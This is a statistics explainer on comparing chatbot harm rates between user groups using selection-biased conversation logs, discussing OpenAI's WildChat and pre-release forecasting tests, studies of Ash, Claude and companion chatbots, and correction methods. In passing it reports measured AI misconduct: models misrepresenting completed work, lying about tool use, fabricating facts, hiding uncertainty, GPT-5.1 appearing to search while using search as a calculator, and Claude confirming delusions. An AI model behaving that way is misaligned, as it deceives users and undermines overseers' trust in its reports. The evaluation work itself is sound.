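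*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) repeated the exercise in India. The Facebook survey had about 25,000 respondents a week and a median effective sample size of 2. A telephone survey that started from a random sample did better, but its 2,700 weekly respondents still gave an effective sample size of only 9. Only 55% of the people it contacted responded, which may explain some of the loss, since a random draw guarantees little if people can then decide whether to take part.

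These effective sample sizes wouldn't apply to a chatbot log. Each study included a time when about half the population had been vaccinated, whereas harmful replies are rare, and the same effective sample size means something different for a rate of 50% than for one of 0.1%. The surveys are more useful as evidence that serious selection bias can persist in very large datasets, even after the organisers weight the responses to match the population's age and gender.

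### When a comparison survives a biased log

The same vaccine data also contain the best evidence in favour of convenience samples. Yang and colleagues checked how well the US Facebook survey measured the difference in vaccination rates between women and men. The median error was 3 percentage points for that difference and 18 points for the overall rate. The effective sample size was 1,999 for the difference, up from 7 for the overall rate.

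The improvement is large because the survey overestimated vaccination among both women and men, so Yang and colleagues removed most of the error by subtracting one rate from the other. The survey still underestimated the gap, and 1,999 is only about 1% of the responses. But the survey correctly showed that women were more likely to be vaccinated, a result an analyst might have dismissed after seeing how wrong the overall rate was.

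Estimates of change over time were even more accurate, with a median effective sample size of 10,113 for the week-to-week change in US vaccination. *The US COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey*, a paper by the survey's own team, argues that the survey's biases were unlikely to change quickly over time or between places. The team considers the survey most valuable for tracking changes over time and making detailed comparisons between regions and demographic groups, and concedes that smaller, more carefully constructed surveys would probably estimate levels more accurately.

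Their argument holds only if the bias is similar in both groups, and what counts as similar depends on the measure. If a survey adds 15 percentage points to both groups' rates, the difference between them is still right but the ratio is wrong. A chatbot log that triples both groups' harm rates also triples the difference, but leaves the ratio unchanged. Since selection multiplies the rate of a rare harm, the rate ratio is the measure most likely to be accurate in a chatbot log.

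A bias can be stable over time but differ between groups. If parents forwarded harmful teenage chats at the same rate every month, a falling trend among teenagers would be real, but the comparison with adults would be wrong.

Unequal selection is less of a problem when a developer wants to know whether a safety fix helped teenagers as much as adults. If harmful teenage conversations are 1.5 times as likely to enter the log both before and after the fix, the factor of 1.5 cancels from the teenagers' before-and-after ratio. Any constant selection ratio for adults cancels in the same way. The test of interaction can therefore be valid when a direct comparison of teenagers with adults is not, although it needs more data. It would fail if the fix also changed selection, for example because news coverage of the fix prompted more parents to forward chats.

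### Restricting the log to similar users

Jager and colleagues, who found less bias in homogeneous samples in simulations, defend convenience samples on different grounds. They argue that a sample limited to one kind of person represents a narrower population, but that researchers can say more clearly which population that is.

For a chatbot log, restriction helps when selection depends on some trait that is distributed differently between the groups. Suppose every teenager and adult has a true harm rate of 0.10%. In country X, harmful conversations are three times as likely to enter the log as harmless ones, whatever the user's age. In country Y they are equally likely. If most of the log's teenagers live in X and most of its adults live in Y, teenagers will seem to fare worse:

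| | Teenagers | Adults | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations from country X | 80% | 20% | |
| Harm rate in the log, country X | 0.30% | 0.30% | 1.0 |
| Harm rate in the log, country Y | 0.10% | 0.10% | 1.0 |
| Harm rate in the log, both countries | 0.26% | 0.14% | 1.9 |

Limiting the analysis to either country gives the right answer and need not sacrifice much statistical power. With 100,000 teenage and 900,000 adult conversations, country X alone would provide 240 of the 260 harmful teenage conversations in the log. The result would apply only to users in X, and the analyst should say so.

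Restriction doesn't help if selection depends on age itself. If parents in both countries forward their children's alarming chats, the comparison within each country is as biased as the comparison across both. An analyst can also restrict a log only by traits it records. For most public logs that means language, so differences in wealth, education or reasons for using the chatbot will remain.

### OpenAI's test of WildChat

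Chatbots have no public equivalent of official vaccination counts, but a provider can compare a public log with its own traffic. Sheahan and Carroll did this at OpenAI for overall rates of undesirable behaviour. They took a random subset of about 100,000 WildChat conversations, removed the final reply from each, and had five newer OpenAI models write a replacement. A judge model graded the new replies for 19 kinds of misconduct, including unsafe replies about self-harm, sexual content and lying about tool use. They compared these rates with estimates for the same models in real use.

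The WildChat rates had a correlation of 0.65 with the production rates, and the best-fitting line had a slope of 1.2, where 1 would be exactly proportional. Ninety-five per cent of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. That is surprisingly good, given that the WildChat conversations were two to three years older than the production traffic. About two-thirds of them contained at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

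The correlation is less reassuring for comparing user groups. The rates spanned four orders of magnitude, so a log could predict them fairly well just by separating common kinds of misconduct from rare ones. A log that correctly showed one kind of misconduct to be a hundred times as common as another might still be useless for detecting a 1.5-fold difference in harm rates between teenagers and adults.

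Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the five models within each category, which is closer to comparing groups. The average rank correlation between WildChat and production was 0.57, well above chance. GPT-5.1 alone had the fault of using its search tool as a calculator while appearing to search the web, and it did so at similar rates in WildChat and production.

Prediction errors were about 37 times as large in six categories as in the others: misrepresenting completed work, promising to work in the background, fabricating facts, lying about tools, using search as a calculator and concealing uncertainty. All six are linked to tasks in which a model uses tools or works through several steps. A few very large errors must account for much of the difference, since so many predictions were within a factor of 11. WildChat contains little of this kind of use, and more data like it would not fill that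 gap.

Because the models wrote new replies, the test mostly measures whether WildChat's users raise the same subjects in the same way as ChatGPT's users. It doesn't show whether the original harmful replies were more likely to enter the log. The result therefore does little to support counting harmful replies in shared links, because users read those conversations before choosing what to publish.

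### How accurate were forecasts from ChatGPT's own traffic?

OpenAI also tested forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations instead of WildChat. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations with an existing model, had its successor write the next reply, and used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the successor would misbehave after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

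For the GPT-5.4 release, the researchers registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour on 6 March 2026, before the model came out. They revised the forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before looking at the production results, which protects the forecasts from hindsight. After seeing the results, they corrected two errors in the forecasts they were comparing against.

Across the releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). A true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically produce a forecast of about 15 or 7. On a logarithmic scale, the forecasts from three releases had a correlation of 0.91 with the production rates. Some categories in the GPT-5.4 test matter especially for teenagers or people in distress:

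| Misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 | Forecast per 100,000 replies | Production per 100,000 replies | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.9 | 12.3 | 1.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |

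Chance could explain part of the error for the rarest categories. The largest error was for using search as a calculator, which was forecast at 1.7 in 100,000 but occurred at 35.2 in 100,000, about 21 times as often. Williams and colleagues traced most of the biggest errors to differences between the test system and the live one, such as how tools behaved. They found that changes in what users wrote mattered less.

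The forecasts from simulated deployments predicted large changes better than small ones. For nine kinds of prohibited content, the researchers compared them with forecasts from deliberately difficult prompts. When the production rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between one model and the next, the simulated deployments predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts. But over all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the simulated deployments were no more accurate than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. The researchers had registered the hypothesis that they would be more accurate, and the results did not support it (p = 0.66).

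When Williams and colleagues used WildChat instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. WildChat identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those comparisons used the same conversations for every model, an advantage that a comparison of teenagers with adults doesn't have.

### Errors compared with the differences between groups

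Many of the group differences in the earlier sample-size calculations were between 1.2-fold and 2-fold, about the same size as the typical forecasting errors. Those errors distort a comparison only to the extent that they differ between the groups. If the forecasts for teenagers and adults were both 1.5 times too high, the ratio between them would still be correct. If the two errors were unrelated, each with a median factor of 1.5, the ratio would typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.8. Two groups with identical harm rates could then easily appear to differ by more than the 1.5-fold gap in the running example.

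Neither OpenAI study reports which of these is closer to the truth, because both give rates by model and type of misbehaviour without separating users by age, language, country or mental health. WildChat's success at predicting overall rates therefore doesn't show that it can be used to compare user groups, and the kinds of harm it predicted badly are a poor choice for such a comparison. OpenAI could check at least some groups by splitting both WildChat and its production data by language and seeing whether the prediction errors are the same for, say, English and Spanish.

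The production data are themselves a selected log. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, programmers' direct use of the models, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats, a ChatGPT feature that some people may prefer for sensitive subjects. If distressed users turn to Temporary Chats more often than others do, even a comparison within this sample could be misleading.

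An analyst with OpenAI's own data would face some unequal selection and would also have limited power to compare groups on the rarest harms. The GPT-5.4 sample contained about 700,000 conversations, and the production rate for unsafe help with self-harm implies about 26 such replies. If the sample were split evenly between two user groups, the analyst would have 80% power to detect a difference only if one group's harm rate were at least about 3.5 times the other's.

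### Checking a log without production data

Outside analysts can't make OpenAI's comparison, but they can sometimes measure one step in the selection. With access to the fuller version of WildChat, an analyst can label its harmful conversations and count how many the moderation filter removed from the public version in each language. Suppose the filter removed 90% of the harmful English conversations, 60% of the harmful Thai ones and hardly any harmless ones. Its selection ratios would be about 0.1 and 0.4, and Thai speakers would seem to get harmful replies about four times as often as English speakers even if their true rates were equal.

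For selection steps that nobody can measure, the analyst can calculate how unequal selection would have to be to change the conclusion. The full log gave a ratio of 1.5 with an interval from 1.26 to 1.78. If teenagers' selection ratio were 1.26 times the adults', the corrected interval would reach 1, and if it were 1.5 times the adults', the whole difference would disappear. A measured ratio of 5 would be much harder to attribute to unequal selection alone, because harmful conversations would have to be five times as over-represented in one group as in the other.

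Judging whether a factor of 1.26 is plausible requires knowing something about how the log was collected. The published flagging rates for WildChat and ShareChat differ by a factor of 1.6, though selection may explain only part of that gap and could be similar across user groups within each log. Still, a factor of 1.26 between teenagers and adults is hard to rule out when parents, schools or the teenagers themselves can affect which conversations enter the log.

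Another check is to repeat the comparison in a log that gathered its conversations differently. If speakers of one language have twice the harm rate of speakers of another in both WildChat and a collection of shared links, a selection effect specific to one log is less likely to explain the difference. If the ratios differ between the logs, at least one ratio is wrong or the logs cover different kinds of users.

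Agreement between logs is weaker evidence than it looks, because different logs can share a bias. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official Covid-19 vaccination rates among people aged 18 to 59. Twenty-nine differed significantly from the official rates, and 24 of those were too high. An analyst who trusted the majority would have overestimated vaccination. Several chatbot logs could mislead in the same way if they all miss the people who keep their worst conversations private.

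## Judging published comparisons: three log studies

Readers of a published log study usually can't relabel the conversations or find out who was missing from the log, but they can use the reported counts to work out which differences between user groups the study could have detected. Three studies from 2026 show how much this varies. Stamatis and colleagues found three failures in 20,000 conversations with a mental-health chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues found more than a thousand serious cases in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, but did not divide them by user group. Chu and colleagues made hundreds of comparisons between user groups, using transcripts from about 200 people.

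### Three failures in 20,000 conversations

Slingshot AI makes the mental-health chatbot, Ash, and employs four of the study's six authors. The researchers drew 10,000 random conversations from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December, but only from users who had agreed to share their data for research. They acknowledge that these users may differ from others in distress, trust or engagement. The sample is random only within this convenience pool, so the results may not hold for all Ash users.

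Stamatis and colleagues counted a failure when a user disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-injury and received no crisis resources, such as a hotline number. Ash could offer these resources in a reply, or a separate safety classifier that monitors users' messages could display them in a banner.

To search for failures, the researchers had a judge model read each conversation four times. If the judge flagged a conversation that the classifier had not, two psychologists reviewed it, and a third settled disagreements. One flag was enough to trigger this review in September, but the researchers required three in December because the looser rule had produced more false alarms than the psychologists could handle.

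| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge raised a flag | 576 | 224 |
| Classifier had already caught it | 300 | 156 |
| Clinicians reviewed it | 276 | 68 |
| Clinicians confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 |
| User got no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

All three failures involved self-injury rather than suicide. One user wrote an ambiguous "SH" as the conversation ended. Ash persuaded another to contact someone but didn't give a hotline. The third, who had received crisis resources a week earlier, wanted to cut themselves and felt better after talking to Ash. Some readers wouldn't call that last conversation harmful, and dropping it would cut the count from three to two. But a conversation with a banner counts as a success whatever Ash said in it, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often Ash's replies were harmful.

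The same three failures also give very different rates depending on the denominator: 3.75% of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed, 0.38% of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged, and 0.015% of the whole sample. The paper emphasises the 0.38%, which depends on how readily the judge raises flags. Under the December rule, the judge would have flagged 482 conversations over the two months instead of 800. All three failures had at least three flags and would still have been among them, so the rate would have been 0.62% with no change in Ash's behaviour. To compare user groups, an analyst should divide by all of each group's conversations, or by all those in which users disclosed a risk.

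The September and December groups are the same size, with three failures in one and none in the other. If the failure rate was the same in both months, the chance that all three would fall in the same month was 25%. That is the most uneven split possible, so three failures are too few to show a difference between any two equal groups, whether months, sexes or languages. Detecting a failure rate 1.5 times as high in one group as in the other would take about 196 failures. At three failures per 20,000 conversations, that would require a log of about 1.3 million conversations, and clinicians would have to read roughly 9,000 of them even under the December rule.

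Stamatis and colleagues also had clinicians read 600 random conversations from the 20,000 without seeing the labels from the judge or the classifier. The clinicians found no failures, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.5% by the rule of three. For a user group with 5% of the conversations, the sample would contain about 30, and the upper limit would be close to 10%. If Ash failed in one of every eleven conversations with that group, a sample of 30 would still have about a 6% chance of showing no failures.

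Even the 600 conversations contain little evidence about crises, because users disclosed a risk in only six of them. Ash gave crisis resources all six times, but with so few cases, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% in such conversations. A group that made up 5% of the sample would have, on average, only 0.3 such conversations.

The study could support a rough comparison of another outcome, risky conversations that the live classifier missed. Clinicians confirmed 80 of them. For example, if Slingshot AI knew its users' sex and the sample contained equal numbers of conversations from men and women, the company could detect a difference of about 1.9 times between their rates of these misses. A difference might arise because the classifier worked worse for one sex or because that sex disclosed risks more often, so the company would also need to count the disclosures in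 each group.

### Over a thousand cases, but no user groups

Sharma and colleagues had far more cases. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and had access to its traffic. They randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from the consumer website Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. Users didn't have to publish or donate their conversations to be included, so the sample largely avoids the selection problems of the public logs, but it covers only one chatbot for one week.

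The study looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those with malicious users. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the remaining 110,233 as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. "Severe reality distortion potential" meant that Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, for example by agreeing that government agencies were conspiring against the user. About 1,140 conversations, or 0.076% of all conversations, received this rating.

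"Potential" here means that the model classified conversations by whether they could distort someone's beliefs, not by whether they did. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues think this figure is probably an underestimate, because people rarely return to a chatbot to report that they have been misled.

With about 1,140 severe cases, the event-count formula gives a smallest detectable ratio of about 1.5 for a user group with 5% of the conversations and about 2.3 for one with 1%. The formula gives a single ratio for both higher and lower rates, but more exact calculations show that higher rates are easier to detect. For the 5% group, the sample could detect a rate 1.4 times as high or one lower by a factor of 1.6. For the 1% group, the factors are about 2 and 3.7. Anthropic could therefore learn something about quite small groups,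 provided that most of the conversations came from different users and the labels were accurate.

The check on the labels was too small to establish that. One person labelled 50 English-language conversations, and Opus 4.5 chose the same severity level 74% of the time. If Opus 4.5 wrongly rated just 0.5% of the 110,233 conversations as severe, about 550 of the 1,140 severe ratings would be wrong, and a check of 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate that low. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

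### Traits of conversations and traits of people

The paper compares kinds of conversation rather than groups of users. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions. The figure was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and under 1% for software development. These large differences could help Anthropic decide where to look for harm. They don't show which people experience more of it, because the same person can contribute to several categories, for example by asking for help with code and later with a divorce.

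The study also rated how vulnerable the user seemed in each conversation. Distortion potential rose steadily with this rating, but this doesn't show that Claude treats vulnerable people worse. A person in severe distress who asks for help with a spreadsheet would probably get a rating of "none".

Comparing harm rates between types of conversation can greatly overstate the difference between groups of people. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply in 5% of conversations about personal distress and 0.5% of all others, whoever the user is. Suppose also that people with depression discuss personal distress in one in ten conversations, and everyone else in one in twenty. Conversations about distress have ten times the harm rate of other conversations, but the overall harm rate is 0.95% for people with depression and 0.725% for everyone else, a ratio of about 1.3.

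The vulnerability comparison also has the circularity problem described earlier, because the same model rated both the user's vulnerability and Claude's conduct from the same transcript. Both ratings could rise with the length of the conversation even if Claude responded to everyone the same way. Sharma and colleagues describe the association as a correlation and note that they couldn't follow users across conversations.

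Anthropic could do better by linking its random sample to information outside the transcripts, such as the country of each user's account. It would also have to allow for differences in which model people use, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 accounted for 62% of conversations that week, Haiku 4.5 for 22% and Opus 4.5 for 13%.

### A rising trend in user feedback

Sharma and colleagues had to use a different log to study change over time, because Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations after a limited period. They used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. In over 500,000 of these from late 2024 to late 2025, the share with moderate or severe distortion potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

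The rise could have happened without Claude becoming more harmful. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, including 40 harmful ones and 500 complaints about code that doesn't work. If a new model halves the complaints about code, users will rate only 750 conversations, and the harmful share will rise from 4.0% to 5.3% even though the number of harmful conversations is still 40. This is an increase in the selection ratio described earlier.

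Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. They found that the rate also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't explain the whole trend. But the users who give feedback might have become more vulnerable, or more open about being vulnerable, and the researchers could not distinguish these explanations from a change in the models.

The study's screening step kept about 22% of a sample of rated conversations but only 7% of the random sample, which gives some idea of how unusual rated conversations are. Part of the gap may be because the two samples cover different periods. Ratings also can't replace labels, because users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential. An analyst who searched only the complaints would miss many conversations where Claude told users what they wanted to hear.

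### Hundreds of comparisons among companion-chatbot users

Of the three studies, only Chu and colleagues' had information about users from outside the conversations. Participants had answered questionnaires on their age, gender, depression, anxiety, loneliness and attachment to the chatbot. The researchers combined the depression, anxiety and loneliness scores to sort people into high and low psychological risk groups.

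The transcripts came from an earlier research project. Users of two companion chatbots, Character.AI and Replika, had donated 553 transcripts, and 145 remained after the researchers removed fictional roleplay and very short exchanges. Another 386 came from 110 people who had chatted weekly for four weeks with a chatbot that the project ran on GPT-4.1.

Together the transcripts contain about 47,000 turns, where a turn is one message from either side. This figure makes the study look larger than it is. Replika accounts for 26,492 of the turns, but they come from 47 conversations with 45 people. Half of those conversations had about 30 turns or fewer, while the average was 564, so a few very long ones supplied most of the text.

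A language model sorted each user message into one of five types, such as distress with an outside cause, a request for help or ordinary chat. It sorted each reply into one of seven, such as advice, emotional validation or a follow-up question. Chu and colleagues then estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each type of reply to each type of message. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what a system seems to favour from its choices. But the results predicted replies nearly as well as simple smoothed percentages, and readers can interpret them in much the same way.

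None of the seven reply types is harmful in itself. Asking distressed users fewer follow-up questions may be a worse way to treat them. But the study did not measure how this affected them, so it compares response styles rather than harm rates.

For each chatbot, the researchers compared seven pairs of groups:

- high and low psychological risk
- strong and weak attachment to the chatbot
- women and men
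- two kinds of conversation content
- three pairs of age bands

Five types of message and seven types of reply gave 35 comparisons for each pair of groups, and 735 in total across the three chatbots. The researchers tested only the 518 in which both groups had at least 20 messages of the relevant type.

The study excluded non-binary users and users who did not disclose their gender from its gender comparisons because there were too few of them. Published results often omit small groups for this reason. The study therefore has no finding about how chatbots respond to non-binary users, which is different from finding that chatbots treat them the same as other users.

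### Correcting for many comparisons

If the groups didn't differ, about 26 of the 518 tests (5%) would still come out significant by chance. Researchers can correct for this in two main ways, and the choice affects what a significant result means.

A family-wise correction keeps the chance of any false alarm among all the tests below 5%. The simplest version, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests. A false-discovery correction is more lenient and aims to keep false alarms to an average of 5% of the results declared significant. The usual method, from Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit of 5% multiplied by its rank and divided by the number of tests. It counts as significant every result up to the last one that falls within its limit.

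Suppose a study makes ten comparisons, and five of them have p-values below 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6 to 10 | above 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.030 to 0.050 |

Without a correction, five results are significant. Four survive the false-discovery correction and two survive Bonferroni's.

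In the companion-chatbot study, 12 differences of more than five percentage points passed a false-discovery correction across the 518 tests. Six concerned conversation content, three age, two psychological risk and one attachment to the chatbot. Chu and colleagues also applied a family-wise correction, which used resampling to account for overlap between the tests. The five results that passed it all concerned conversation content, not psychological risk, age or gender. The researchers regard only these five as confirmed.

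The five results are weak evidence about how chatbots treat different people. On Character.AI, one content group consisted mostly of requests for coding help and the other of talk about relationships, loneliness and mental health. Character.AI gave advice 46 percentage points less often in the personal conversations, but only in response to messages that showed no vulnerability. We would expect a chatbot to give less advice in small talk than in a coding lesson. Four of the five results concern messages that showed no vulnerability.

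The five findings are also not independent, because the shares of the seven reply types must add up to 100%, so when one falls, others have to rise. The drop in Character.AI's advice and the 27-point rise in its small talk and other filler are largely the same change, and two of the three GPT-4.1 results are linked in the same way.

Chu and colleagues conclude that on the two companion platforms, content affects replies more than who the user is. That may be right, but a difference between conversations about coding and heartbreak is easier to detect than one between two overlapping groups of people. That psychological risk didn't pass the stricter correction is weak evidence that it doesn't matter. When users described distress with an outside cause, GPT-4.1 asked follow-up questions 27 percentage points less often if they were at high psychological risk, a result that passed the false-discovery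 correction. When users expressed internal distress, Replika asked follow-up questions 26 points more often if they were at high risk, but that result passed neither correction. Both results are worth testing in a new study with more participants.

When users asked for help, GPT-4.1 gave advice 28 points less often to the middle age band (28 to 36) than to the youngest, and 30 points less often than to the oldest. Both differences were significant, but the youngest and oldest bands differed by only 2 points, so a few atypical people in the middle band could account for both results.

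Over the four weeks, the share of GPT-4.1 replies that asked distressed users a follow-up question also fell, by about 6 percentage points a week after distress with an outside cause and 8 points after internal distress. This is better evidence of change than the Claude feedback data because the project tracked the same 110 people, although 54 of the 440 possible weekly transcripts are missing. A simpler analysis confirmed only the decline after distress with an outside cause.

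### Why significant results from small studies are too large

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes it less likely that a reported difference is due to chance alone, but it doesn't correct the estimated size of that difference. A study with low power can reach significance only if chance exaggerates the difference, so the significant differences it reports are too large on average.

For example, the one-tenth log has 10,000 teenage and 90,000 adult conversations. If adults have the expected 90 harmful conversations, teenagers need at least 17 for their rate to be significantly higher, but with a true ratio of 1.5 they will have 15 on average. An analyst who measured a ratio of exactly 1.5 would have to report that it wasn't significant. Only analysts whose logs happened to contain extra harmful teenage conversations would have a significant result to publish.

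| True ratio | Chance of a significant result | Average measured ratio when teenagers' rate is significantly higher | Significant results that point the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 78% | 2.2 | almost none |
| 1.5 | 34% | 1.9 | under 0.1% |
| 1.1 | 6% | 1.8 | 8% |

Statistically significant estimates from this log will tend to be about 2, whether the true ratio is 1.1 or 2.0. With the full log, if the true ratio were 1.5, significant estimates would average close to 1.5.

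Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the average overstatement among significant results the exaggeration ratio, or Type M (magnitude) error. A significant result with the wrong sign is a Type S error. For estimates that follow a bell curve, they calculate that significant results overstate the true effect by an average of only 12% when power is 80%. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50%, and wrong signs become one below about 10%.

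Their main example is a survey of 2,972 people, in which the most attractive parents had a daughter first 56% of the time, compared with 48% for other parents. The gap was statistically significant, but research on birth ratios suggests any real difference is well under one percentage point. Even if it were a full point, a significant result from a survey of that size would overstate it about eightfold on average and would have a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction. The sample was large for a psychology study, but far too small to estimate such a small difference reliably.

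Subgroup comparisons are especially prone to exaggeration. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (2009) points out that subgroup effects are more uncertain than overall effects, which makes large estimates more likely. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) finds the same problem in comparisons of language classifiers, where exaggeration grows with smaller test sets and smaller true differences between the models.

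Strict corrections for multiple comparisons make exaggeration worse, because a difference has to be larger to count as significant. Suppose high-risk users really get 10 percentage points fewer follow-up questions, and the study's standard error is 8 points. Results in the right direction that are significant at the 5% level will average about 20 points. If the correction requires a p-value below 0.001, they will average about 29. The 27-point difference for GPT-4.1 could be an overestimate of this kind. The correction is still worth making because it removes false alarms, but the differences that remain significant will probably shrink when someone repeats the study.

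To judge how much a result might be exaggerated, Gelman and Carlin recommend choosing a plausible true difference from other research and calculating what a study of the same size would find. The study's own estimate is unsuitable because it may already be inflated. Another option is to pull noisy estimates towards zero. According to *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026), this partly corrects the exaggeration if the analyst has a realistic idea of how large such differences usually are, but can make it worse if the analyst overestimates them.

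*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that Type S and Type M calculations don't help researchers design studies or interpret results, and recommends testing whether an effect exceeds a minimum size that matters. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, notes that Gelman now describes the calculations as mainly rhetorical and not something he would use in practice. The dispute is about which calculation researchers should do, not about the arithmetic in the table above. A minimum-size test is easy to apply to harm rates. If a developer cares only about ratios above 1.2, the full log passes because its 95% interval starts at 1.26, but the one-tenth log doesn't because its interval starts at 0.87.

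### Questions to ask about a log study

A reader can put these questions to any study that compares chatbot harm between user groups, and most of the answers should be in its methods section or appendix:

- How did conversations get into the log? If users or their families could act after seeing a reply, would one group have been more likely to do so than the other?
- Does each group consist of people or of conversations? Did the researchers learn the trait from a source other than the transcripts they searched for harm?
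- How many harmful cases did each group have, and from how many users? If the paper gives only a total, multiplying it by the group's share of the conversations gives a rough count. With fewer than six cases in all, two groups of equal size can't differ significantly.
- What did the researchers count as a case, and what did they divide by? A rate among flagged conversations changes whenever the judge's threshold does.
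- Did people check the judge's labels separately in each group, on enough harmful and harmless conversations to reveal a difference in errors?
- If the study found no significant difference, how large a difference does its confidence interval allow?
- How many comparisons did the researchers make, including those they mention only in an appendix, and how did they correct for them?
- Which groups did they merge or leave out because of small numbers?
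- If a difference was significant, what is the smallest difference that could have been? When that minimum is larger than other evidence suggests the true difference could be, the published estimate is almost certainly too big.

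## Getting a better comparison: adjustment, oversampling and replay

If a log is too small, or may sample groups unequally, an analyst can adjust the existing data, collect better data, or run recorded messages through the chatbot again. Adjustment usually takes the least effort, but it corrects only for traits that the log records.

### Weighting to known totals

If a provider publishes the share of its conversations that comes from each country, an analyst can weight a log to match. Each conversation's weight is its country's published share divided by that country's share of the log, so conversations from under-represented countries count for more.

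In the earlier example of countries X and Y, teenagers appeared to have 1.9 times the harm rate of adults only because 80% of the teenage conversations but 20% of the adult ones came from X, where the log over-represented harmful conversations. Suppose the provider's figures show that each country actually produces half of each group's conversations. Teenage conversations then get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 if they come from X and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 if they come from Y. For adults, the weights are reversed. Both groups' weighted harm rates are 0.20%, so the false difference disappears. That rate is still twice the true 0.10%, because weighting corrects the mix of countries but not the over-representation of harmful conversations within X.

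Weighting also makes an estimate less precise, since it depends heavily on the conversations with large weights. The statistician Leslie Kish gave a simple formula for the cost:

design effect = 1 + CV²

CV is the coefficient of variation of the weights, their standard deviation divided by their mean. The teenagers' weights have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5625, so the design effect is about 1.56. This means that 100,000 weighted conversations give about as much precision as 64,000 unweighted ones.

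Kish's formula assumes that harm is equally common among conversations with large and small weights. In this log it isn't, and a direct calculation gives a design effect of 1.09 for teenagers and 2.03 for adults. The adults' large weights fall on conversations from country X, where the higher harm rate in the log adds more random variation. The formula is therefore best used as a quick check before labelling. After labelling, the analyst can resample whole users and recalculate the weights each time, which also accounts for users with several conversations.

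Very large weights are a warning sign. If one harmful conversation has a weight of 20, the result depends on whether that conversation happened to enter the log. Kireyev used weights to compare refused and answered requests, and left a model out of the main results if its refused conversations had an effective sample size below 100 after weighting.

### Multilevel regression with poststratification

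Weighting becomes unreliable when an analyst adjusts for several traits at once. Five age bands, 50 countries and 20 languages make 5,000 combinations, or cells. A million conversations would put an average of 200 in each cell, and at a harm rate of 0.1%, at most one cell in five would contain a harmful conversation.

Survey researchers handle such sparse data with multilevel regression and poststratification. Kennedy and Gelman, in *Know your population and know your model*, recommend it to psychologists who work with convenience samples. Applied to a chatbot log, the method has four steps:

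1. Find out how many conversations the whole population has in each cell.
2. Fit a multilevel regression that predicts harm from the recorded traits.
3. Use the regression to estimate the harm rate in every cell, including cells with little or no data.
4. Average the cell estimates, counting each cell in proportion to its size in the population.

If cell k has N_k conversations in the population and an estimated harm rate of θ_k, the last step is:

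harm rate = Σ N_k θ_k ÷ Σ N_k

To compare teenagers with adults, the analyst does this sum once over the teenage cells and once over the adult cells.

What makes the regression "multilevel" is partial pooling. An ordinary regression with a separate term for each language would estimate the Welsh harm rate from Welsh conversations alone. A multilevel regression treats the languages' rates as spread around a common average, estimates how wide that spread is, and pulls each language towards the average. It pulls hardest on the languages with the least data. In a simple case with one trait, on the logarithmic scale:

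pooled log ratio = measured log ratio × τ² ÷ (τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the typical spread between languages and SE is the standard error of the language's own estimate. The ratio compares the language with the average.

Suppose 9 of 3,000 Welsh conversations are harmful, a rate of 0.30%, which is three times an average of 0.10%. A count of 9 has a standard error of 1/√9, or 0.33, on the logarithmic scale. If the other languages typically differ from the average by a factor of about 1.2, τ is about 0.2. The model keeps 26% of the measured log ratio, so the estimate falls from 3 times the average to 1.34 times, with a 95% interval from 0.96 to 1.87.

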